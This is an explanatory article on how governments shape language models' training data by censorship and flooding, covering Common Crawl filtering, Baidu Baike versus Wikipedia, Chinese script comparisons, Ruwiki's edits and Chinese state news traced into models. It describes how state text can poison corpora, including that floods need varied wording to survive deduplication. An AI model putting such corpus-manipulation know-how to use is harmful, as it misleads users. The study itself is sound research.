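# How states shape language models' training data by censorship and by flooding

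## How a state can change what a language model learns

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a corpus, a very large collection of text mostly copied from public web pages. The companies that build models choose which pages to keep, but they have little influence over what people publish. Governments often have much more. A government can censor criticism by deleting it or frightening people out of writing it, which leaves gaps in the corpus. It can also flood the corpus by publishing favourable text in bulk, so that everything else makes up a smaller share.

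Censorship and flooding are older than language models and are usually aimed at people. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, political scientists at the University of California, San Diego, examined how censorship affects training data and noted that very little work had studied how governments shape it. By 2026, researchers had found Chinese state-scripted news in an open training corpus, and a network of pro-Kremlin websites in the public archive from which many corpora come.

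### From web page to answer

A web crawler is a program that visits web pages and stores copies of them. Large developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a free archive that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 for researchers who could not afford to crawl the web themselves. It releases a new crawl roughly every month, and the November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. The developers of Beam, a model from the same month, started with 245 billion raw pages, which came partly from Common Crawl and partly from other providers (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Open corpora with different names often come from the same source. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) notes that Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu all derive from Common Crawl, and the team that pooled them for that model had to remove the overlap. Many models therefore share any slant in Common Crawl's coverage.

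Publishers partly control what a crawler stores. A file called robots.txt lists the parts of a site that crawlers may visit (they can ignore it), and a sitemap lists the site's pages, which makes the whole site quick to copy. Common Crawl's program fetches raw HTML and does not run JavaScript, so if a site loads its articles by script, the archive stores pages without the article text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains these details. A state that wants crawlers to copy its text can publish it on plain HTML pages with a full sitemap and no paywall. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that state-owned outlets often have no paywall because they do not face the financial pressure that private newspapers do.

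A state can also make pages unreachable. Tech Policy Press' *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool* describes research on Venezuela and on attacks that overload a news site's server until no page will load. Such attacks work against sites anywhere in the world. The research was about readers, but a crawler that requested a page during an attack would presumably fail to load it too.

Developers then discard most of the crawl. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its whole training process, gives an unusually full account. The team began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents, many of them repeat captures of the same page. They removed spam and adult sites, very short or very long texts, texts full of symbols or internal repetition, and everything that was not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the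 removal of exact and near copies, cut these to 9.7 billion. The team sorted the remainder by topic and quality score, then drew the final mix from it. About 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the original number, contributed to that mix and made up 76.1% of its tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text).

A page's truth and sponsorship don't affect whether it meets these criteria, so well-edited propaganda is about as likely to pass as other well-edited prose. A page in Common Crawl is not necessarily in anyone's training data, a caveat DFRLab attaches to its own audit of the archive. A state can also prescribe the filter itself for developers under its jurisdiction, as China does with its rules for training data.

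In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of this text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to improve its predictions slightly. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter stage on about 100 billion selected ones. By this point, a state's text is either in the training data or not. In post-training, which comes next, developers use example conversations and preferred answers to shape how the model responds and what it refuses. Governments influence this stage mainly through companies they can regulate, which worried many commentators when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Waight and colleagues distinguish that direct control from the influence they study, which works through the text and requires no power over the developer.

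In the last step, retrieval, the chatbot searches the web while the user waits and uses the pages it finds in its answer. OpenAI runs separate programs for training and retrieval. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User can open a page to help answer a user's question. A site owner can allow GPTBot and block OAI-SearchBot, or the reverse. The same article can reach an answer through training or through retrieval, and a state that publishes for chatbots may be aiming at either.

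### Why retrieval is easier to repair

A retrieved page still has an address, so if it belongs to a propaganda site, the AI company can blocklist the domain and keep it out of the next answer. According to OpenAI, even a site owner's request to be removed from ChatGPT's search results takes only about 24 hours to take effect.

The effect of any one text used in pretraining is spread across the model's weights and mixed with the effects of everything else in the corpus. DFRLab's conclusion that the only fix is a full and extremely expensive retraining is probably too strong, since further post-training can change what a model says about a subject. But Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove particular training influences without damaging the model, and they think extensive retuning of the answers might remove a visible symptom but leave the underlying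 influence in place.

Influencing a model through its training data is also slow. Olmo 3's web text ends on December 31, 2024, and the model came out nearly a year later, so a government that wants to influence what chatbots say about this week's events has to do so through the pages they retrieve. The advantages of training are that its effects are permanent and that it hides where a claim came from. A chatbot can link to a page it retrieves, which lets the reader open and judge it, but pretraining separates a claim from whoever made it. Waight and colleagues compare the result to laundering.

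### Fear, friction and flooding

Most state influence on a corpus happens before any crawler collects the text, and for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Roberts's work on China offers a way to classify this influence. She developed the scheme in her dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), and in her book *Censored* (2018). Her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) defines fear as censorship that threatens punishment, friction as censorship that makes information harder to find and spread, and flooding as censorship by distraction or dilution.

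In Roberts's account, fear mostly affects journalists, activists and people with large followings. Ordinary users face friction, often without noticing. After Google stopped filtering its Chinese search results in 2010, the government slowed the company's services until only about a quarter of requests to Gmail got through. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013, and many of the young people Roberts interviewed did not know that the state was behind the delays. Her best-known figure on flooding, from work with Gary King and Jennifer Pan, is that people working for the government write about 448 million distracting social media posts a year under pseudonyms.

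All this depends on readers' impatience. Roberts told Henry Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that small differences in convenience change what people read. Impatience doesn't limit crawlers, so the scheme needs some adjustment before it applies to a corpus. Fear becomes the most thorough method, because text that nobody dared to write is in no archive. Friction by deletion removes a post for later crawlers as well as for readers. Blocking, another form of friction, removes less. A crawler in the United States can still reach a foreign site behind the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites inside China, so the corpus loses only what Chinese users would have written there. Readers can learn, with some effort, to skip the cheerleading used for flooding, but a pretraining run includes whatever the filters let through.

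Roberts counts fear, friction and flooding as censorship. When describing a corpus, it is more useful to limit the term to fear and friction, which keep text out, and to treat flooding separately because it adds excess text.

*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) applies this argument to AI. Censorship and propaganda make a country's text more uniform, and that text also influences systems built in democracies, because developers everywhere want more data. Authoritarian states can also use text from democracies. A program that detects subversive writing needs samples to learn from, and a successful censor has few at home, so the samples come from the open internet of the democracies. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) gives this example and also explains why the problem varies so much by language. By Yang's figures, more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live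 in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia, so a developer who wants text in those languages has to take most of it from online spaces that the two governments manage.

### By-product or aim

Some of the documented cases involve removal and others addition, and in only some of them did the state have language models in mind.

| | Models not the target (passive) | Models the target |
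|---|---|---|
| **Text removed** | Censorship of online encyclopaedias in China, which Yang and Roberts studied | China's rules on what developers may put in a training corpus |
| **Text added** | News that the Chinese state scripts for newspapers, which Waight and colleagues traced | The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which DFRLab audited; an Israeli government contract for content aimed at chatbots |

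"Passive" in the upper row means that the gap in the corpus is a by-product of censoring people. Officials block an encyclopaedia to keep citizens from reading it, and they do not intend the effect on a model that later learns from the smaller encyclopaedia. News scripted to persuade newspaper readers also affects models unintentionally.

Intent is much harder to establish than effect. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been "indirect and unintentional", and their companion article in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. DFRLab judges that the Pravda network is "almost certainly" meant to influence them. The two views are compatible because they mostly concern different publishers, but DFRLab's is still an inference about motive.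 Unintentional influence can also become deliberate, because a government that scripts news for its citizens has a reason to write for crawlers too once it knows that state media reach models.

### The same share by two routes

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about a protest, 400 of which criticise the government. If a censor deletes 300 of the critical ones, 100 critical documents remain out of 700, or 14.3%. If the government instead publishes 1,800 favourable documents and nothing is deleted, 400 out of 2,800 are critical, which is also 14.3%.

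In general, if *c* of *N* documents are critical, deleting *d* of them changes the critical share exactly as much as adding *d*(*N* − *c*)/(*c* − *d*) favourable ones. The number of additions needed to match each deletion rises as more documents are deleted. In the example, it takes 600 additions to match 200 deletions, 1,800 to match 300, and 23,400 to match 390. No number of additions can match the deletion of all 400 critical documents.

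If only proportions mattered, a model would learn the same from either corpus. But the developer has different options in each case. After the flood, all 400 critical documents are still there, and if the developer can recognise the 1,800 additions and filter them out, the critical share returns to 40%. Even a filter that catches only 90% of them raises it to 34%. After the deletion, filtering can't help, because it only removes text. The developer could restore the 40% share by using each of the 100 surviving critical documents four times, but anything reported only in the 300 deleted documents would still be missing. Older crawls may include a few of those documents if they were collected before the deletion, but they won't include what people were too frightened to write.

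The example treats all documents equally, but real pipelines do not. If the 1,800 favourable documents were near-copies of 18 articles, deduplication like that of Ettinger and colleagues would reduce them to about 18, and the critical share would stay above 39%. A state therefore has to vary the wording of the documents it floods the data with if they are to survive deduplication. *MobileLLM-R2* notes that duplicated text inflates memorization, so any copies that remain can have a disproportionate effect.

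Quality scores can raise or lower a source's share of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues illustrate their sampling method with a curve that discards the lowest-scoring 40% of documents on a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times. Under such a curve, a polished article from a state news agency could appear seven times in the training data, while a hastily written eyewitness post could be left out.

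The effect of censorship or flooding also depends on language. Olmo 3's web text is English, so a flood in Chinese would hardly affect it. In a multilingual model, answers tend to draw most heavily on text in the language of the question, and Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest for languages that are scarce in the corpus and spoken mostly in one country. The 300 deleted documents may well have counterparts in English, and the model may have learned from those. But someone who asks in Chinese about the protest could still get an answer based mostly on the 700 documents the censor left.

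## Censored encyclopaedias and the two Chinese scripts

In the protest example, the number of deleted documents is given as 300, but researchers who study a real corpus have no list of what was deleted. Instead, they can compare a censored text with one in the same language and on the same subjects that the censor did not control. If the two differ most on the subjects that censors care about, censorship is a plausible cause. Researchers have made such comparisons between two Chinese encyclopaedias, between texts in the two Chinese scripts, and between Russian Wikipedia and an edited copy of it.

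### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off from its start in 2001 and has blocked it continuously since May 2015. Mainland readers mostly use Baidu Baike, the search company Baidu's online encyclopaedia. Its editors must register under their real names, and every edit is reviewed before publication. They may cite only government outlets, such as the news agency Xinhua, on national leaders, politics and the military. When Yang and Roberts tried to create pages called "June Fourth Movement" (the 1989 protests) and "Wu'erkaixi" (a well-known activist), the site returned an error.

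The blocking also weakened Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced its page views by about 3 million a day. They also cite a study of the 2005 block, which found that contributors outside China wrote less too, because they had fewer readers. By 2019 Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and researchers building Chinese language software were increasingly using it as training data.

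Yang and Roberts compared the encyclopaedias through word embeddings, a standard input for language software before large language models took over. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case, which a program adjusts until words that appear in similar company have similar lists. The numbers work like coordinates, so it is possible to measure whether "democracy" lies closer to "stability" or to "chaos". For a target word *t*, the score is

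*s*(*t*) = average cos(*t*, positive words) − average cos(*t*, negative words)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two words, which is larger the more closely they point the same way. One list of positive and negative words followed the Communist Party's own propaganda themes, with stability and prosperity on one side and chaos and decline on the other. The second list came from a general dictionary of evaluative words. The effect size is the difference between the average scores in Baike and in Wikipedia, divided by the standard deviation. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

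| Target words | Propaganda list | General list |
|---|---|---|
| The Communist Party | 1.05† | 1.39† |
| Social control | 0.70† | 0.68† |
| People the party praises | 0.59† | 1.17† |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27† |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73† |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33† |
| Democracy | −0.50† | −0.56† |
| Freedom | −0.62† | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66† | −0.09 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91† | 0.50 |

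A negative number means that Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia, and a dagger marks a one-sided p-value that rounds to 0.05 or less. Democracy scores lower in Baike on both lists. Freedom and collective action score lower only on the propaganda list, so Baike links them with disorder and decline without being more negative about them in general. The gaps for historical events, such as the Cultural Revolution, are small. When Yang and Roberts replaced Baike with the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, the differences from Wikipedia were similar in size.

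People the party denounces are the odd case, strongly negative on one list and positive on the other. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baike has too little text about them to produce firm associations. For two thirds of the 18 such people they checked, Chinese Wikipedia had more pages linking to the person than Baike did, although it was a sixteenth of the size. If they are right, deletion leaves a model with a vague, not necessarily hostile, picture of a dissident. The method can also compare only words that occur in both sets of embeddings, so it would miss a name that censors had removed completely.

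To test whether the differences matter in practice, Yang and Roberts built programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. They hand-labelled about 5,000 general headlines for training and 12,628 politically loaded ones for testing, then trained three kinds of classifier, changing only the embeddings within each kind. This made little difference to overall accuracy. The best classifier, a small neural network, labelled 82.8% of headlines correctly with Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's.

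The classifiers made different errors, though. Headlines about freedom scored lower on average with Baike's embeddings than with Wikipedia's, by 0.13, 0.06 and 0.04 in the three classifiers, and headlines about collective action by 0.13, 0.07 and 0.05. Headlines about people whom the party praises scored 0.06 higher in all three. Scores for headlines about the party itself, surveillance, social control and historical events did not differ consistently. One headline reported that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human coders and a Wikipedia-based classifier labelled it positive, while the Baike-based one labelled it negative. These differences are modest, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed them and might have preferred Baike.

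Yang and Roberts write that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because it influences who becomes an editor, what editors know and what they are willing to write, as well as what reviewers reject. They consider Chinese Wikipedia the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baike. Even if they are right, Baike's article on a national leader both lacks what reviewers rejected and includes what Xinhua wrote. The large effect for the Communist Party could therefore come from missing criticism or from added praise, which would look much the same in the embeddings.

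### The same question in two scripts

Word embeddings were a component of language software that few people ever saw. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for the same influence in chatbots' answers by comparing the two Chinese scripts. Ahmed and Knockel work at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies internet censorship. Mainland China mainly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model can tell them apart because the characters have different computer codes. If a model learned its Simplified Chinese from more heavily censored text, its answers in that script should be closer to the official line.

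Their most striking example is the prompt "Tell me about the Uyghur people". In Simplified characters, ChatGPT described music, dance, farming and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people in recent years. In Traditional characters, it described surveillance, mass internment and genocide by the Chinese government. *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, an earlier abstract by Ahmed and Knockel (2024), attributes the same two answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the 2025 tests did not include. The example therefore comes from an older model, and the argument depends on the larger experiment.

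The researchers prompted seven models between November 2024 and January 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, and Llama 3.2. All are now well behind the most capable models. The team left out Chinese-built models, whose developers censor answers on purpose. The sensitive subjects were 582 keywords from Chinese blocklists, 500 people from a US database of China's political prisoners, and 65 political, religious and American subjects the team chose by hand. The control group was 491 ordinary nouns. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each script.

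The team then applied four measures to the answers. They counted refusals and treated a difference in either direction as potential evidence of censorship. They used a sentiment program to score how opinionated each answer was, expecting blander answers in Simplified characters. They trained word embeddings on the answers and checked how close the subjects were to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives, again expecting weaker opinions in Simplified. Finally, they used their own classifier, CensorshipDetector, which rates a text from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored).

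CensorshipDetector was trained on 587,819 Baidu Baike articles, labelled censored, and on Chinese Wikipedia, labelled uncensored. It correctly classified 99.98% of the encyclopaedia articles held back from training, an accuracy so high that it may partly reflect the two sites' house styles. The researchers therefore also tested it on news, where it labelled 93% of 3,007 Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the *New York Times*' Chinese edition as uncensored, for an overall accuracy of 91%. That makes house style a less likely explanation, but state media articles are propaganda as well as censored text. A high score means that an answer resembles what mainland outlets publish, but doesn't show whether omission or promotion caused the resemblance.

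Counting the significant results (p < 0.05) in the study's appendix gives the following totals, with seven models for each measure.

| Measure | Chinese prompt, sensitive subjects | Chinese prompt, ordinary nouns | English prompt, sensitive subjects | English prompt, ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Opinion in answers | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| CensorshipDetector | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
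| Embeddings of answers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 28 | 17 | 8 | 15 | 13 |

With Chinese prompts, sensitive subjects produced about twice as many significant differences as ordinary nouns. Ahmed and colleagues take this as evidence that censorship is the cause. But ordinary nouns still produced eight significant results in 28 tests, where chance alone should produce one or two, so the two scripts evidently lead to different answers even on uncensored subjects.

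The refusals also fit the hypothesis badly. The seven models together refused 9,835 times in Traditional characters and 7,850 times in Simplified, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. Sexual keywords drew the most refusals. This looks more like safety training that works unevenly in the two scripts than an effect of Chinese censorship. Without the refusals, the contrast for Chinese prompts shrinks to 11 significant results against 7, out of 21. Even that somewhat overstates the difference, because there were more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, and a larger sample makes a difference of the same size more likely to reach significance.

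The best evidence comes from CensorshipDetector's results for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models. On sensitive subjects, it classified significantly more of their answers as censored in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional (p < 0.001 for all three), and none of the three showed this pattern for ordinary nouns. Six of the seven models were also more positive in Simplified about subjects that support the government. For both Claude models, however, CensorshipDetector labelled almost none of the Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of the Traditional ones. Because the researchers used a one-sided test, they recorded this as no evidence of bias.

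Ahmed and colleagues also asked the question in English and told the model to answer in one of the two scripts. They conclude that this reduced the bias in most models without removing it, and that the language of the question and the language of the answer both matter. This conclusion is hard to assess because, with English prompts, the ordinary nouns used as controls produced 13 significant differences and the sensitive subjects 15. Most of the remaining bias may therefore be a general difference between the scripts.

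In a separate check on the likely source, the team searched Common Crawl for 326 domains that follow China's information controls, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325 of them. Ahmed and Knockel report that the exception was Macao's government website. The search shows that such text is available to almost anyone who trains on Common Crawl, but not how much of it there is. It also provides evidence mainly about what the state adds, because it could not find pages that censors had removed.

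### What else differs between the scripts

The strongest rival explanation for these gaps is that models handle the two scripts differently even without censorship. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared the scripts on tasks with no political content. They gave 11 models the definitions of 110 everyday things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, such as pineapple (*boluo* on the mainland, *fengli* in Taiwan), and asked for the word. When the question was in Traditional characters, models repeatedly gave the mainland word for an average of 37.5 of the 110 items. The reverse error, a Taiwanese word in reply to a Simplified question, affected only 4.4.

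Lyu and colleagues trace much of this to the amount of text. The mainland versions of the words that models got wrong were relatively common even in collections of Traditional Chinese. Even without censorship, developers would have more mainland than Taiwanese text to train on. The mainland has about 60 times Taiwan's population, and Taiwan's copyright law exposes developers to criminal liability if they train on local text without permission, as *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

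Quantity doesn't explain everything. In a second task, models had to pick an employee from ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names, with no other information about the candidates. Most models favoured the Taiwanese names. The names' popularity didn't account for this. More likely causes were preferences for particular characters and differences in how models split the two scripts into tokens. A gap between the scripts can therefore favour either one for reasons that have little to do with politics.

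The word task also points to an error in the opposite direction. If models often answer questions in Traditional characters with mainland words, then their Traditional answers draw partly on mainland text and are not a fully uncensored baseline. The gap that Ahmed and colleagues measured would then understate how much mainland text affects Chinese answers overall.

Their control group of ordinary nouns deals with only some of this, because it can reveal a difference that affects every subject, such as tokenization, but not one confined to politics. People in Taiwan would write about Xi Jinping differently from people in Beijing even if China had no censors, because they live under another government and have their own stake in the dispute over the island. A better control would be political subjects on which the two societies disagree but which Chinese censors ignore, though there are probably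 few. Ahmed and colleagues concede that cultural differences and the quantity of text may contribute, and that they know too little about the training data to make a firm causal claim.

### Ruwiki, a copy with a known original

Most of these rival explanations can be ruled out if the censored text began as an exact copy of the free one. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a fork (a separately developed copy) of Russian Wikipedia. Its editors altered the copied articles to comply with Russian law. In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) used edit histories to find the last version of each article that the two sites shared, then listed every sentence, category and reference that Ruwiki's editors had added, deleted or changed.

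They compared 1,925,452 articles, using data from May to September 2023. Ruwiki had left 97.3% of them untouched and changed 33,664, or 1.75%, though in almost half of those it changed only formatting, tags, references and the like. Another 17,745 were unavailable on Ruwiki. The changed articles were unusually popular, accounting for 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and Wikipedia's editors reversed one another's changes to them almost twice as often as on the untouched articles. Ruwiki had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine.

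About 44% of the edits concern the war. The largest group, 24.2%, changes the listed location of occupied places from Ukraine to Russia, so that a bay in the Dnipro delta went from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to "Kherson region of Russia". Another 11.2% remove words like "invasion" and "war", and 8.2% rewrite descriptions of sanctions. One biography said its subject was under sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the Ruwiki version names the same sanctions lists without giving a reason. Many other edits are housekeeping or legal labels, such as tags on articles about medicines and 18+ marks on articles about adult films. These percentages are approximate because an OpenAI model summarised the edits, helped sort them into groups and judged how well they fitted.

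Ruwiki's editors mostly replaced text. They deleted mentions of Ukraine's parliament from 2,358 articles and added mentions of the "Donetsk People's Republic" to 1,598. The references they deleted most often pointed to Ukrainian government sites, and those they added most often pointed to the Russian government or to occupation authorities. Substitution is neither clearly censorship nor clearly flooding. The encyclopaedia stays almost the same size, and a count of favourable and critical documents would barely reflect an edit that changes a few words to place a town in another country.

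The record of Ruwiki's deletions and additions is incomplete. Some of the unavailable articles may have been restricted rather than deleted, and Trokhymovych and colleagues did not examine pages that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch. They think there were few such pages, since new pages take more work, but their data would not include any that were added in bulk. The edits were more concentrated in weekday office hours than Wikipedia's, possibly because paid staff made many of them, or just because Ruwiki's editors live in fewer time zones.

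The study measured the text, not its effect on any model. In 2023 Medeyko announced that Ruwiki's data would be used to train language models. Kommersant's interview with him, *Вопрос достоверности данных становится критическим* (August 2026), put Ruwiki's audience at 13 million and discussed its cooperation with Yandex, the Russian search company. Developers elsewhere could also collect Ruwiki's articles in a general web crawl. If their corpus held both encyclopaedias, deduplication would probably treat a lightly edited article and its original as near copies and keep only one, not necessarily the original.

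Russian Wikipedia still has about 45 million monthly users in Russia, but on November 19, 2026 Russian prosecutors said they had warned the Wikimedia Foundation, which owns Wikipedia, that they could label the foundation an "undesirable organization". Kolomychenko (2026) writes in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”* that the label could expose Wikipedia's writers and editors, and anyone who donates or shares a link, to criminal charges. If Russia blocked the site outright, Russians could still read it through a VPN but could not edit it, because Wikipedia does not accept edits made that way. Russian Wikipedia would then depend mostly on writers abroad, so later comparisons with Ruwiki would reflect where the writers live as well as censorship, as the Chinese comparisons already do.

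## China's scripted news in training data

Trokhymovych and colleagues listed the edits that turned Russian Wikipedia into Ruwiki, but they could not show that any model had learned from Ruwiki. Waight and colleagues tried to trace Chinese state text from a government script to a chatbot's answer. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep their training data secret, so no single experiment could trace the whole path. The team instead ran six studies, which *Nature* published in May 2026. In two they searched for state text in training data, in one they added it to a small model's training data, and in three they compared commercial models' answers in different languages. They acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all six.

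The researchers traced what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected, whichever outlet prints it. The first part of their collection is 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022. Some of the same researchers had predicted in earlier work that these articles followed scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Both party and commercial newspapers printed them, so readers could not identify them by the newspaper's name. The second part is 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political doctrine and supplies approved news. The technology company Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Publicity Department.

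### State phrasing in an open corpus

CulturaX is a public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, built by cleaning and deduplicating Common Crawl data. Its Chinese part contains 189,486,611 documents. In spring 2024 the team compared these documents with the state-coordinated articles, using the cosine similarity of their counts of five-word sequences. If a web page contains *a* distinct sequences, an article contains *b*, and *k* of them appear in both, the similarity is roughly *k*/√(*ab*).

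A similarity of 0.2 or more counted as a match. For example, a page of 1,600 sequences and an article of 400 would have to share at least 160, or 10% of the page and 40% of the article. The threshold is low because a crawled page usually contains advertisements and other material besides its main text. Two research assistants checked the threshold on a random sample. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% showed copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

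Just over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, such as Xi Jinping or the National People's Congress, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. The team repeated the comparison with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua and almost ten years of transcripts from the main state television news. More documents matched, and political subjects again had the highest rates.

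Waight and colleagues write that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Good Authority and Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) repeat the figure. But this comparison counts state text wherever it appears on the web, and Wikipedia's text only at Wikipedia's own address. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, 0.13% of documents matched and the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is a fairer figure. This lower ratio probably also reflects censorship, since the blocks that Yang and Roberts described have discouraged people from writing for Chinese Wikipedia.

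Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, though that is higher than the 7.64% for all Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included Xinhua and a site owned by the party's Beijing committee, but also the sites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Some of this text comes from outlets that have to print the scripts, but Waight and colleagues think it is more common for standard party phrasing to spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering it. Brandon Stewart, a Princeton sociologist on the team, told Princeton SPIA that the phrasing recirculates through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment.

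This makes the text hard to filter out. A developer who blocklisted every government and news site on the team's list would leave almost 88% of the matches in the corpus. Deduplication evidently doesn't remove them either, since CulturaX was already deduplicated. Most of the matching documents share only passages with a state-coordinated article, and many combine unrelated content on one page. People who reuse the state's phrases seem to provide the varied wording that lets a flood of text survive deduplication.

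The 1.64% figure probably overstates the number of copied articles. A match shows only shared phrasing, so a document made largely of stock phrases could match without being copied from a newspaper. The two collections also cover only some of what the Chinese state scripts or selects, so the figure probably understates how much text the state has influenced.

### What commercial models can recite

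OpenAI and Anthropic might have filtered scripted news out before training. To check, Waight and colleagues used a memorization test, which gives a model the start of a known text to see whether it reproduces the rest. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. They cite an estimate of 1% for one model with 6 billion parameters, and the rate rises with a model's size and with how often a text is repeated. A model would therefore usually fail to complete a random sentence from a scripted article, even if the article was in its training data.

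The team chose phrases that the models were more likely to have memorized. They used a statistical procedure to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from the rest of Chinese CulturaX, and about as many that are typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and had it complete the phrase. They then counted the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's ending into the real one, and divided that count by the length of the longer ending. A phrase counted as memorized if the result was below 0.4.

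The five models tested, GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. One state phrase that a model completed character for character calls on readers to follow Xi Jinping's thought and strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses". The ordinary phrases included website boilerplate, such as the notice that reposting an article does not imply agreement with it.

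Slogans are formulaic, so perhaps a model could finish one without having memorized it. The team tested this by looking up how the openings continue in a sample of about 9.5 million CulturaX documents. The sample contained only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with 6.5% of the state openings, so the state openings should have been harder to complete by guessing.

But Party slogans appear in so many places that a model could have learned them without reading any scripted articles. The team therefore ran a second test on longer passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of the passage. In roughly 32,500 attempts, the models produced 50 near copies, 26 of them by Claude Opus. One, a passage about training legal officials,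 was exact.

Several of the other 49 passages are weaker evidence because they are condolence messages with almost the same wording, including Xi's to Lebanon after the Beirut port explosion and to Russia after a plane fire in Moscow. Waight and colleagues present the passages only as proof that such articles were in the training data, and make no claim about how many. Even so, the results make it unlikely that OpenAI or Anthropic had removed all Chinese state news from these models' training data.

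### Adding scripted news to a small model

A model can contain a text without the text changing its answers. The ideal test would be to train a large model several times from scratch with different amounts of state news, but this would cost far too much. The team instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Its original training data included very little Chinese and probably almost no Chinese state media.

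They gave separate copies of the model three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted articles from party and commercial newspapers
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- CulturaX documents of similar length, after removing any that resembled a state-coordinated article

Each copy received up to 64,000 examples, and the team saved a version after every 6,400. They then gave every version the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a base model without the added pretraining. If the added text had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

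After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The table paraphrases two sets of answers, and those from trained models were given after training on 64,000 examples.

| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
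|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government strictly punishes misconduct |
| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| CulturaX | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |

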